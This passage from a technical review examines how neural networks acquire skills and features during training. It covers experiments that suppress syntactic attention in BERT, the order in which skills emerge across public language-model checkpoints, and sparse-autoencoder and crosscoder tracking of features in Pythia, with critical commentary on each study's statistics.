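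The order in which the network learned parent and child functions depended on how often it had to answer questions about each. When questions about children were 1.1 times as frequent as questions about parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were 5 times as frequent, it learned most of the children first, even though the functions were the same. So a network can learn a child function before it can correctly answer questions about the parent.

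Frequency alone doesn't explain the result at 1.1, where the network learned the parents first even though they were slightly rarer. But the parents may not have helped, because a child's answer depends on more bits than its parent's and might take longer to learn anyway. A clearer test would remove the parent questions, keep the number of child questions in each batch the same, and check whether the network learned the children later.

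## Grammar and syntactic attention in BERT

In the parity experiments, researchers choose the tasks, so they know which skills could help with others. With ordinary text, they have to find a structure inside the network, guess what it is for and keep it from forming. Chen, Saphra and colleagues did this for grammar in a study they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It is the main attempt to test dependence by suppressing an internal structure while a language model trains.

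The model was BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018. Instead of predicting the next word, BERT learns to predict a hidden 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. Its attention heads can therefore attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

### Attention that follows sentence structure

A dependency tree, a common way of drawing a sentence's grammar, gives every word except the main verb a single parent, the word it belongs to. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". If the training program hides "nests", its neighbours in the tree, "ugly" and "builds", are the best clues, because the missing word has to name something ugly that a bird can build.

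Trained BERT models contain attention heads that specialise in grammatical links between words. One head may connect adjectives with their nouns, and another may connect verbs with their objects. Chen and colleagues call this pattern *syntactic attention structure*.

To measure it, they turned attention into guesses about parents. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$, the head's guess for the parent of word $i$ is

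$$\text{parent}_h(i) = \arg\max_j\ \max(\alpha_{ij},\, \alpha_{ji}),$$

the word with the strongest attention to or from word $i$. For each type of link, they picked the head that guessed best. The *unlabelled attachment score*, or UAS, is the share of words whose parents these heads find. The researchers measured it on 1,000 newspaper documents with annotated grammar. The head for objects gets "nests" right if it connects the word most strongly with "builds", and wrong if it connects it most strongly with "ugly". A high UAS means that someone could read much of the tree off the attention. As with a probe, it doesn't mean that the network uses the tree.

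The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". To score a sentence, the researchers hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that BERT gave to the hidden tokens. BERT is correct when the grammatical sentence scores higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.67 is less than halfway from guessing to perfect accuracy.

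### The structure forms first

Chen and colleagues trained BERT from three random initializations. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS rose sharply at the beginning of this drop, then levelled off while the loss was still falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply only after UAS had levelled off.

They dated each change by the point where a curve $f$ bends upwards most:

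$$\text{onset} = \arg\max_t\ \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Unlike an emergence time, this onset doesn't depend on a pass mark. The jumps also appeared when the researchers measured the attention on grammatical neighbours and the relative probability of the two sentences, instead of counting right and wrong answers. They appeared again when training was measured by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps.

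These checks make it unlikely that the jumps are measurement artefacts, but they don't show whether the first jump helped cause the second. Both might just need a certain amount of text. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the effect of the amount of text from that of the length of training. They trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and evaluated each model at the checkpoint with its lowest validation loss. UAS rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes.

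Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model, in which heads picked up the strongest features first and weaker ones as the dataset grew. Their calculation covers only the solutions that minimise the loss on each dataset, not the path training takes to reach them. In that model, features appear in a regular order without any earlier feature preparing the network for a later one. Grammar could come after syntactic attention in BERT for a similar reason.

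### Rewarding and penalising the structure

To find out whether the ability depended on the structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j), \qquad \gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h}\alpha_{ij}^{(h)} + \max_{h}\alpha_{ji}^{(h)}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for guessing hidden tokens. $D(x_i)$ contains the words whose parent is $x_i$, and the maxima run over all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative one rewards it. If the strongest attention from "nests" to "builds" is 0.8 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, then $\gamma$ is 1.1. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the pair adds only 0.0011 to the loss, but a passage of 512 tokens contains hundreds of such pairs.

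Because of the maxima, the penalty always falls on whichever head currently has the strongest attention for a pair, so moving the link to another head doesn't avoid it. An automatic parser identified the grammatical neighbours in the training text.

The table shows averages and standard errors over three runs after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens at 256 passages of 512 tokens per step. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and the models were briefly trained on each task before being tested on it.

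| Syntactic attention during training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

With suppression throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP showed a clear onset, and the final grammar score was 0.07 worse than with normal training. That difference is a little under twice its standard error, which is modest evidence for a claim about necessity.

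Comparing suppression with promotion strengthens the case. The promoted models had a much higher loss than the suppressed ones and did worse on GLUE, but they were better at grammar, so a general decline in quality can't explain the suppressed models' low BLiMP score. The results after 300,000 steps also support this. The suppressed models had almost caught up on GLUE (0.73 against 0.74) but still scored lower on BLiMP (0.62 against 0.75), though both BLiMP scores had a standard error of 0.05.

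Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early in training and raised it later. It did not clearly improve grammar at 100,000 steps, so having more of it than a network normally develops doesn't seem to help.

The penalty has a similar effect in models other than BERT. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied a similar penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2, which read only from left to right. UAS stayed very low and BLiMP scores fell. The penalised models also tended to predict human reading times better by the end of training, which was what Aoyama and Wilcox wanted to explain.

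### A strategy that competes with the structure

Chen and colleagues also found that the loss in the suppressed runs began to drop at around 6,000 steps, much earlier than in normal training. For a short time, the suppressed models did better than both the normal and the promoted ones. The researchers concluded that suppression had let another useful strategy develop sooner.

They think this strategy relies on which words occur anywhere in the passage and depends little on their positions. To check, they hid one word in segments of different lengths and measured the probability the model gave it. In the suppressed runs, predictions improved first for the longest segments, then for progressively shorter ones. In normal training, all lengths seemed to improve at once, but the checkpoints were further apart, which could have hidden a similar order. The suppressed models also gave the nearest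 words much less of their attention.

On its own, this is weak evidence of competition. Grammatical neighbours are often close together, so a penalty on attending to them directly pushes a network towards distant words. Chen and colleagues also trained models in which they switched the penalty off after different numbers of steps, and how these models behaved afterwards is more informative.

Switching the penalty off after 3,000 steps gave the best loss at 100,000 steps. The structure then formed earlier than in normal training, and UAS rose more steeply. Chen and colleagues suggest that in the first steps the network learned word associations that later helped it build the structure. The benefit was small, and it may be slightly overstated because they chose the 3,000-step setting for having the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps the loss was 1.55 with or without the early penalty.

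Longer suppression had the opposite effect. The later the researchers removed the penalty, the later and weaker the rise in UAS, until no clear rise remained. A network that had already gone through the early drop in loss didn't form the structure in the usual way, even though the penalty was gone. This result is better evidence that the two compete, and it resembles the critical periods found in vision networks.

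A brief initial period of relying on word associations seems to help syntactic attention develop, while a long one prevents it. Grammar depends at least partly on syntactic attention. A researcher who tried only permanent suppression of syntactic attention would have seen the harm to grammar and missed the benefit of suppressing it briefly at the start.

Networks did worst when the researchers removed the penalty while the other strategy was emerging. Their loss, GLUE and BLiMP results were all worse than those of networks released from it later, although those networks also failed to recover the structure. The pattern was much the same when the researchers tested every network exactly 50,000 steps after its release, so a shortage of time after release doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues propose that a bad optimisation step does unusually lasting damage while a network is changing fast,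 but they did not test that explanation separately.

### How necessary is "necessary"?

The abstract's claim that the structure is "necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities" is too strong for grammar as a whole. At 100,000 steps, normal models scored 0.24 above chance and suppressed models scored 0.17 above it. At 300,000 steps, the suppressed models kept about half of the normal margin. Only the abrupt improvement in grammar disappeared, so the dependence is facilitating rather than strict. Chen and colleagues concede near the end of the paper that "the model eventually discovers alternative ways to represent some of them".

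Some of the remaining ability might come from syntactic information that the penalty did not block, since the penalty covers only direct attention between a word and its parent. Information could still travel from "builds" to a third word in one layer and from there to "nests" in the next, and UAS would not measure this.

The penalty may also have blocked too much. "Ugly" is next to "nests", so penalising their link also discourages a head from attending to adjacent words, which is useful for much besides grammar. Chen and colleagues reply that they made the intervention as narrow as they could, and that whatever it affected must at least be strongly associated with syntactic attention. They add that the sharp rise in grammatical ability always followed the onset of the structure, even when they shifted that onset to different times.

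The second reply has some force, because a coincidence of timing wouldn't persist when the timing is changed. But lifting the penalty frees all the attention it had suppressed, syntactic or not, so grammatical ability would follow whichever kind it depends on. A control penalty, like the random omissions in Şahin and colleagues' copying experiment, would help distinguish the two. Researchers could penalise attention between words that are equally far apart but have no grammatical link, then see whether BLiMP scores fall as much.

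Another objection comes from Chen and colleagues' own data. Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with higher UAS weren't better at grammar and didn't have a lower loss. Aoyama and Wilcox take this to mean that the strength of the attention patterns doesn't explain a model's eventual grammatical ability.

That conclusion is compatible with dependence if the network needs only a certain amount of the structure. All 25 models had trained normally, so they could all have had enough. Chen and colleagues found some support for such a threshold in the promoted models, where grammatical ability began to improve rapidly before UAS had levelled off. Training networks with several strengths of penalty would test for a threshold properly. If there is one, BLiMP scores should stay flat as UAS declines, then drop once UAS falls below it.

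### Do finished models still use these heads?

A network that needs syntactic attention to learn grammar may not need it afterwards. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this in the smallest GPT-2 model, where earlier researchers had found four attention heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed".

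They scored the model's choice of continuation on a scale where 1 matches its choice after "The flower is" and 0 matches its choice after "The bed is". The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The model still mostly treated the flower as the subject, although the heads that supposedly identify subjects were all attending to the bed.

Redirecting four random heads instead often had a similar effect. When Timkey and Linzen compared only the two continuations, random heads had the larger effect in 12 per cent of their resampled comparisons, so the subject heads didn't clearly have more effect than random ones. When they compared all possible next words, the figure was 3.5 per cent, below their 5 per cent threshold.

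Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also reach the verb by other routes, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and now be vestigial. If the second is right, syntactic attention is a transient prerequisite, like the selective neurons in image classifiers. They couldn't test this because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints. Combining their result with Chen and colleagues' can't settle it either, since one comes from GPT-2 and the other from BERT. Repeating the redirection on checkpoints of a single model, from before and after its grammar improves, would show whether the heads lose influence.

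### Patterns and their contexts in an artificial grammar

In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (September 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for an order of learning in a language simple enough to control completely. They trained small BERT-style models on strings of seven symbols. Symbols from categories A and B appear only in the patterns BAA and ABA. A string with BAA also contains one symbol from category M, and a string with ABA contains one from category N. The remaining symbols are random.

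Both patterns contain two As and one B, so M and N occur equally often with each category. A network can tell M from N only by whether the symbols come in the order BAA or ABA. Wang and colleagues call the relations inside a pattern *internal* and those between a pattern and its surroundings *external*. In English, the internal relations would make up a construction such as "gave Mary a book", and the external ones would link it to the contexts where people use it.

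In the main model, the representations of A and B had separated by step 4,000 and those of M and N by step 39,200. The researchers then trained 100 more models from different random starts and measured how much probability each gave to the right category at hidden positions. These models also generally learned the internal relations first, but with more overlap than the abstract's phrase "consistently precedes" suggests. They began to learn the contexts of a pattern as soon as they showed signs of detecting the pattern at all.

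Wang and colleagues believe that a pattern becomes a unit once the network has learned it, and that the network then learns where this unit occurs. In their experiment, they only observed this order. They also trained a model on a control language in which ABA replaced every BAA, so that M and N appeared around the same pattern. That model never separated M from N, even after 1.5 million steps, which confirms that the other models had used the patterns to tell them apart. But a test of dependence would have to block the patterns while leaving their contexts learnable, and this control removes the difference between M and N altogether.

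The internal relations may also come first because they are more reliable. A and B appear only inside the patterns, whereas half of the strings that contain an M have no pattern. The researchers added those strings to make M and N statistically independent, but this also weakened the link between M and BAA.

The same language could be used for an actual intervention. Researchers could first train some networks on strings with the two patterns but no M or N, and others for just as long on strings with the As and Bs in random order. Both groups would then train on the full language. If the networks that had already learned the patterns needed fewer steps to separate M from N, learning the patterns would have helped them learn the contexts.

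## The order of skills and features in language model pretraining

Researchers can retrain a small BERT model with one structure suppressed, but doing this with a model that has billions of weights is usually too expensive. For larger models, they mostly study public checkpoints from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some test what a model can do at each checkpoint, and others look for the features inside it. Both groups have found that skills and features appear in a fairly regular order, but they have observed training without preventing anything from forming.

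### An order that many models share

Liu and colleagues asked whether different language models learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, finding the plural of "child", translating "hello" into French or naming the capital of Afghanistan. They also built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations. The models had 410 million to 13 billion weights and came from four families whose developers publish checkpoints: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from its first trillion tokens of training, or first 300 billion for Pythia.

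The paper's main table of correlations covers ten models, which form 45 pairs, though its list of models omits one of them, Pythia-2.8B. The rank correlation between two models' emergence orders averages 0.81 across these pairs. It is lowest, at 0.64, between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia, and reaches 0.93 between some of the larger OLMo models.

The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about who a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to produce plurals and "-ing" forms, then to translate. Last, they learned many harder tasks, including many that combine simpler ones.

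How well the models agree depends on what counts as having learned a task. The researchers tried four other definitions on the 36 pairs:

| When a task counts as learned | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| At 50 per cent accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| At 80 per cent accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| At half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
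| At 80 per cent of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

The rule about three checkpoints in a row matters because some tests are very short. Three logic tests have 12 questions each, with two possible answers per question. A model that guesses gets at least 10 right about 2 per cent of the time, so over 20 checkpoints it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing at least once by luck, if its guesses changed at each checkpoint. The correlation hardly falls under the stricter rule, so lucky passes don't explain the agreement.

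The much lower agreement under relative thresholds is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues fairly object that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being any good at the task. But fixed thresholds also have a problem, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking. Two models that learned the same 50 of 100 tasks in unrelated orders would still have a rank correlation of about 0.86, because the same 50 unlearned tasks would tie for last in both rankings. Twelve of the composites require the answer to be spelled backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero. If only those twelve of the 91 tasks tied for last and the rest came in unrelated orders, the correlation would be 0.34. Ties therefore probably inflate the agreement under fixed thresholds, but there would have to be many more of them to account for all of it.

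### From "bonjour" to "HELLO"

One composite task has two components, translating French words into English and changing lower case to upper case. The prompt gives a few French words with their English translations in capitals, then "bonjour", and the only correct answer is "HELLO".

Suppose a model passes the test of capitals at 60 billion tokens and the test of translation at 200 billion. If it passes the composite test at 200 billion or later, the order is as expected. If it passes the composite at 150 billion, before the translation test, Liu and colleagues call this a weak inversion. Passing it at 40 billion, before both component tests, would be a strong inversion.

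Of the researchers' 76 cases, 54 were in the expected order, 19 were weak inversions and three were strong ones, but it isn't clear what they counted as a case. A case can't be a pair of a composite and one component, because in some cases the composite came before "both" components. Counting the 38 composites twice, perhaps at two thresholds, would give 76. The researchers said they would count every combination of composite, component and model, which would give at least 684 cases.

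If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, each of the three outcomes would occur about 25 times, so the tendency is real. But the rule is generous because it counts ties as the expected order, and ties are common when checkpoints are far apart. Liu and colleagues put the gap at roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. The rule also counts a composite that the model never learns as coming after its components. If the 76 cases are the 38 composites counted twice, the twelve backwards tasks could account for 24 of the 54 successes, leaving 30 successes in the other 52 cases.

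A perfect score wouldn't distinguish dependence from difficulty either, but the existing data could help without any new training. If "HELLO" comes after translation no more reliably than after unrelated tasks as hard as its components, such as forming plurals, the order reflects difficulty in general.

An inversion shows that a model can learn a composite without first passing the component's test, but the model may still have needed the component skill. All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. The simple version of this task asks for the first letter of a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word, so the component's test may be harder than what the composite needs. A model can also sometimes give the first letter of a translation without translating, because some words start with the same letter in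 both languages, as "hello" and the Spanish "hola" do.

A component's test can also be too easy. The test of capitals contains only single letters, so a model that turns "b" into "B" may still be unable to turn "hello" into "HELLO". In that case, the composite would appear later than its component partly because of how the component was tested.

### Predicting the curve of a composite task

To predict the learning curves of composite tasks, Liu and colleagues summarised each task as a vector $v$, usually the average of the model's activations at the end of the prompt, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The similarity between two tasks is

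$$K(v_i, v_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The predicted curve for a composite is a combination of the other tasks' curves, based on these similarities. For "HELLO" in the 7-billion OLMo-2 model, the prediction was off by less than 2 percentage points on average. For the reverse task, from English into French capitals, it was off by about 7.

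The fit was good overall, but the researchers measured it with a squared correlation, which ignores errors in level. A predicted curve that is always 20 points too low can still score a perfect 1. When only simple tasks go into the prediction, the squared correlation averaged over the nine models falls only from 0.75 to 0.69, while the average error more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.24. So the simple tasks predict the shape of a composite's curve nearly as well as all the tasks together, and their errors are mostly in its height. We would expect roughly this if composites improve at about the same time as similar simple tasks but score lower, because the model has to get two things right at once.

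The method also needs prompts that the model has already answered correctly. It can't forecast a composite that no checkpoint can do yet.

### Parts that wait a long time for each other

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) examines when a model learns to build a form from a stem and an ending if the prompt shows both parts but not that combination. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model could copy the right stem, identify what each ending stood for and reproduce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before it preferred the missing one. Its accuracy on a choice between four answers rose above chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of questions.

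The researchers blocked pieces of the prompt at different checkpoints and found that the nearest ending mainly determined the answer at first. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the form the prompt required became more important. This shift looks like a missing prerequisite that tests of the separate parts would not reveal. But an older OLMo model switched back and forth several times and settled only after its accuracy had started to rise, so the order isn't the same in every model.

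Neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues changed how a model was trained. *Logic Before Language* (2026) comes closer to an intervention because it compares models that were trained on formal derivations before any language with models that weren't, using many of the same tasks.

### Recognising a feature at the next checkpoint

A test of "HELLO" is the same test at every checkpoint, but a feature can change while the network trains. To list a network's features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

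$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $a(x)$ is the network's activations at token $x$, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is at that token. $f_i(x)$ is zero for most features.

Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on a checkpoint from step 10,000 and another on a checkpoint from step 100,000, and each has a feature for plural nouns. The two features will have different index numbers, because each autoencoder orders its dictionary arbitrarily. Comparing their directions may not match them either, because the direction that represents the same information can change during training. The words that activate a feature can also change. A feature for the word "teachers" might gradually widen into one for plural nouns, and whether it is still the same feature is partly a matter of definition.

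One solution is a dictionary that all the checkpoints share. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of many checkpoints together:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta} a^{\theta}(x) + b\Big), \qquad a^{\theta}(x) \approx b^{\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta}$$

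Here $\theta$ stands for a checkpoint. Each feature has a single activation $f_i(x)$ shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction $d_i^{\theta}$ at each checkpoint. The crosscoder's training loss penalizes $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^{\theta}\rVert$, so the direction shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. The direction's length therefore indicates how strong the feature is at that checkpoint. Because the activation is shared, the method assumes that a feature responds to the same tokens throughout training. The feature that widened from "teachers" to plural nouns would probably show up as two features, one fading while the other grows.

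Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate autoencoder for every checkpoint, then matched features between neighbouring checkpoints. For each possible pair, they computed the correlation $r$ between the two features' activations on 20,000 tokens. They chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, kept matches with $r$ of at least 0.5, and treated each chain of matches as the history of one feature.

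A correlation of 0.5 means that the two activation patterns share only a quarter of their variance. After two such links, the last feature could be unrelated to the first, because if A and B correlate at 0.5, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. This seems not to have happened to the features that matter most in the study, since the researchers report that these features' activation patterns at step 1,000 already correlated highly with the final ones.

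In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Wang and colleagues started training each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, so that a feature would keep the same number. This took less than a twentieth of the usual training steps, but in some of their examples a number still came to represent something else. They found that features for single tokens existed from the beginning, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later.

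To see how abruptly features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens that activated each feature most at the end of training. They measured how similar the network's activations at those tokens had been at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations at random tokens. For most features, the similarity grew gradually. But because this method selects tokens using the finished model, it can track only features that survived, and it would miss a prerequisite that later disappeared, such as the selectivity that rose and fell within a few epochs in image classifiers. Stecher and colleagues' analysis has the same limitation, because it concentrates on features that lasted for most of training. A crosscoder can detect short-lived features if enough of its checkpoints fall within their lifetime.

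### Statistics first, then features

Ge and colleagues applied their method to one middle layer in each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. After that they turned more slowly.

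The loss had already fallen steeply before step 1,000, which raises the question of what the network had been learning. A model that knows only how common each token is can't get its average loss below the entropy of those frequencies,

$$H = -\sum_x Q(x)\,\log Q(x),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the share of token $x$ in the text. If it also knows which token tends to follow which, it can reach a lower limit, which researchers can calculate in the same way. In this early period the predictions of both Pythia models came close to these simple statistics, and their loss approached the corresponding limits. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

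The crosscoders are designed to find features that are active on few tokens. Knowledge of word pairs might be spread over activity that they can't separate, so the lack of new features before step 1,000 may partly be due to the method. The results also show only the order of the two phases, not that learning word pairs makes the later features easier to learn, although the brief suppression experiment with BERT is weak evidence that early word associations can help.

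Most features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues report that most stayed above a minimum strength in more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. That percentage understates how much of training the features lasted through, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and survived to the end would be present in only 21 checkpoints, or 66 per cent.

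More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. The researchers had a language model rate 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

In the larger model, previous-token features arose at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order seems to match what researchers know about induction circuits, but the induction features arose late. The models that Olsson and colleagues followed formed induction heads between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which would correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, at about 2 million tokens per step. The induction features in this one layer may therefore be specialised ones that developed long after the first working circuit, so their timing doesn't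 show when the circuit formed or what it depended on.

### Which features choose "are"

Ge and colleagues also connected features to an ability. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not with "desk". They measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is" and compared the sentence with one that begins "The teacher". If $m$ is the preference, $x$ the original sentence and $\tilde{x}$ the changed one, the contribution of feature $i$ is approximately

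$$\big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

The first factor is how much the feature's activity depends on whether the subject is plural, and the second is how much the preference would change with that activity. The approximation is exact only if the rest of the network is linear, so the researchers averaged the slope over several points between the two sentences.

Features for plural nouns appeared first. A feature that marks phrases such as "near the desk" came later, followed by two that detect where such a phrase ends. Which of these three phrase features contributed most changed as training continued. Removing a few tens of the top features destroyed the model's performance on the task, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it.

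These ablations are good evidence of run-time dependence at each checkpoint. They don't show that the network needed the plural features to learn the phrase features. It might have learned the phrase features anyway, because a marker for the end of a phrase is useful in many sentences where number doesn't matter. In this task, though, that marker helps only if the network also represents the subject's number, so the plural features are a reasonable target for a training-time intervention.

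### Fifty features that stay

Stecher and colleagues make the bolder claim that a small set of early features supports much of what comes after. They trained autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They selected features with a stable history in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, which gave 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, 73 per cent of the smaller model's selected features and 59 per cent of the larger model's were present.

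The selection rule guarantees part of this result. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present in at most three of the six checkpoints, so it can never qualify. Stricter rules leave the number of early features at 37 and remove only later ones, and a feature must be present at the first checkpoint to be present at all six. Stecher and colleagues nevertheless argue that a stricter rule strengthens the finding, since 86 per cent of the features that last for five checkpoints and all of those that last for six were present by step 1,000.

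About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the random network, so a feature present by step 1,000 was not necessarily learned by then. This fits the other two studies' findings, since even random weights give different tokens different activations, and a feature for a single token needs little more than that.

To find out how much the finished model relies on these features, the researchers removed all of them together and measured the increase in loss. They compared this with removing two other groups of about the same size. One consisted of features that were equally high in a hierarchy of broad and narrow features but hadn't lasted as long. The other consisted of features at the bottom of the hierarchy that were active about as often as the persistent ones. The table gives the increases with 95 per cent intervals:

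| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| High in the hierarchy, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to about 41 per cent of its previous value.

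In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two groups overlap from 0.51 to 0.90, so the evidence that persistence matters there is weak, though a difference is still possible. Stecher and colleagues describe the persistent features as about 91 times as important as those at the bottom of the hierarchy. This ratio means little because the effect of removing the bottom group can't be distinguished from zero.

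The larger model provides better evidence. Its intervals are narrow and far apart, and the gap between the persistent features and those that were merely high in the hierarchy reappeared in training runs with other random seeds. But removing features from the bottom of the hierarchy harmed performance more than removing non-persistent ones from the top, the opposite of the result in the smaller model. This may be because the researchers matched the bottom group, but not the top group, to the persistent features on how often the features are active. Both comparison groups differ from the persistent features in more than persistence, so neither comparison isolates its effect.

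In the smaller model, almost all of the measured increase in loss from removing the persistent features comes from 19 features that the researchers could hardly interpret. These respond mainly to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, to the symbol that replaces unreadable text, or to other stray text. Removing them increased the loss by 0.91, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which include features for word endings and for sentence openers such as "However", increased it by 0.001.

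The set of tokens that activate a feature is fixed early in training, but the feature's direction, and so its effect on the network's predictions, keeps changing. When Stecher and colleagues gave the finished features the directions they had at step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the features altogether.

A simple statistical model could use feature activity at step 1,000 to tell a feature that would persist from another feature about four times out of five, mainly by how widely it was active. Picking the persistent features out of the whole population is much harder because they are rare. Of the 37 features the statistical model ranked highest in Pythia-160M, only four persisted.

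### Nested activity is not descent

The hierarchy comes from comparing the tokens on which features are active. If $T_u$ is the set of tokens that activate a broad feature $u$, and $T_v$ the set for a narrower feature $v$, the researchers connect them when a large enough share of $v$'s tokens also activate $u$:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{\lvert T_u \cap T_v\rvert}{\lvert T_v\rvert}$$

By the end of training, chains of such links connected the persistent features to 64 per cent of all active features in Pythia-160M and 53 per cent in Pythia-410M. Stecher and colleagues write that the persistent features "recruited" the others and seeded their development.

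This kind of overlap depends only on which tokens activate two features, so a feature for "However" would be nested inside a feature for sentence openers even if the network had learned each from scratch. Many of the links are also hard to read as a general feature giving rise to a special case. For example, a feature whose strongest tokens include "crime", "brew" and "played" is nested under a feature for openers such as "If" and "Following". That opener feature is in layer 8, and several features below it in the hierarchy are in layer 2. Activity in layer 8 can't influence layer 2 while the model processes a token, although gradients flow back from later layers to earlier ones during training.

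One safeguard against chance overlap looks faulty as the appendix describes it. The researchers divide $s(u,v)$ by the product of the share of tokens that activate $u$ and the share that activate $v$, and require the result to exceed 2. For two unrelated features, $s(u,v)$ is about equal to the share for $u$, so the result is about 1 divided by the share for $v$. If $v$ is active on 1 per cent of tokens, the result is about 100 and the unrelated pair passes easily. This may only be an error in the description, and the researchers also use other safeguards, including a threshold for $s(u,v)$ that they tuned to admit few chance links.

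The reported growth of the hierarchy also needs a correction. In Pythia-160M, the share of active features connected to the persistent ones rose by 33 percentage points between step 1,000 and the end of training. About 17 of those points came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the number of connected features barely changed, from 1,396 to 1,415, but the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295. The total fell mostly because the autoencoder for the last layer stopped finding usable features. In Pythia-410M, the share grew from 23 to 53 per cent without such a collapse, so later features in that model increasingly shared contexts with early ones. Stecher and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Showing that later features descend from early ones would require suppressing the early features during training and, as a control, suppressing other features that are active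 just as often.

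## Changing what a network learns first

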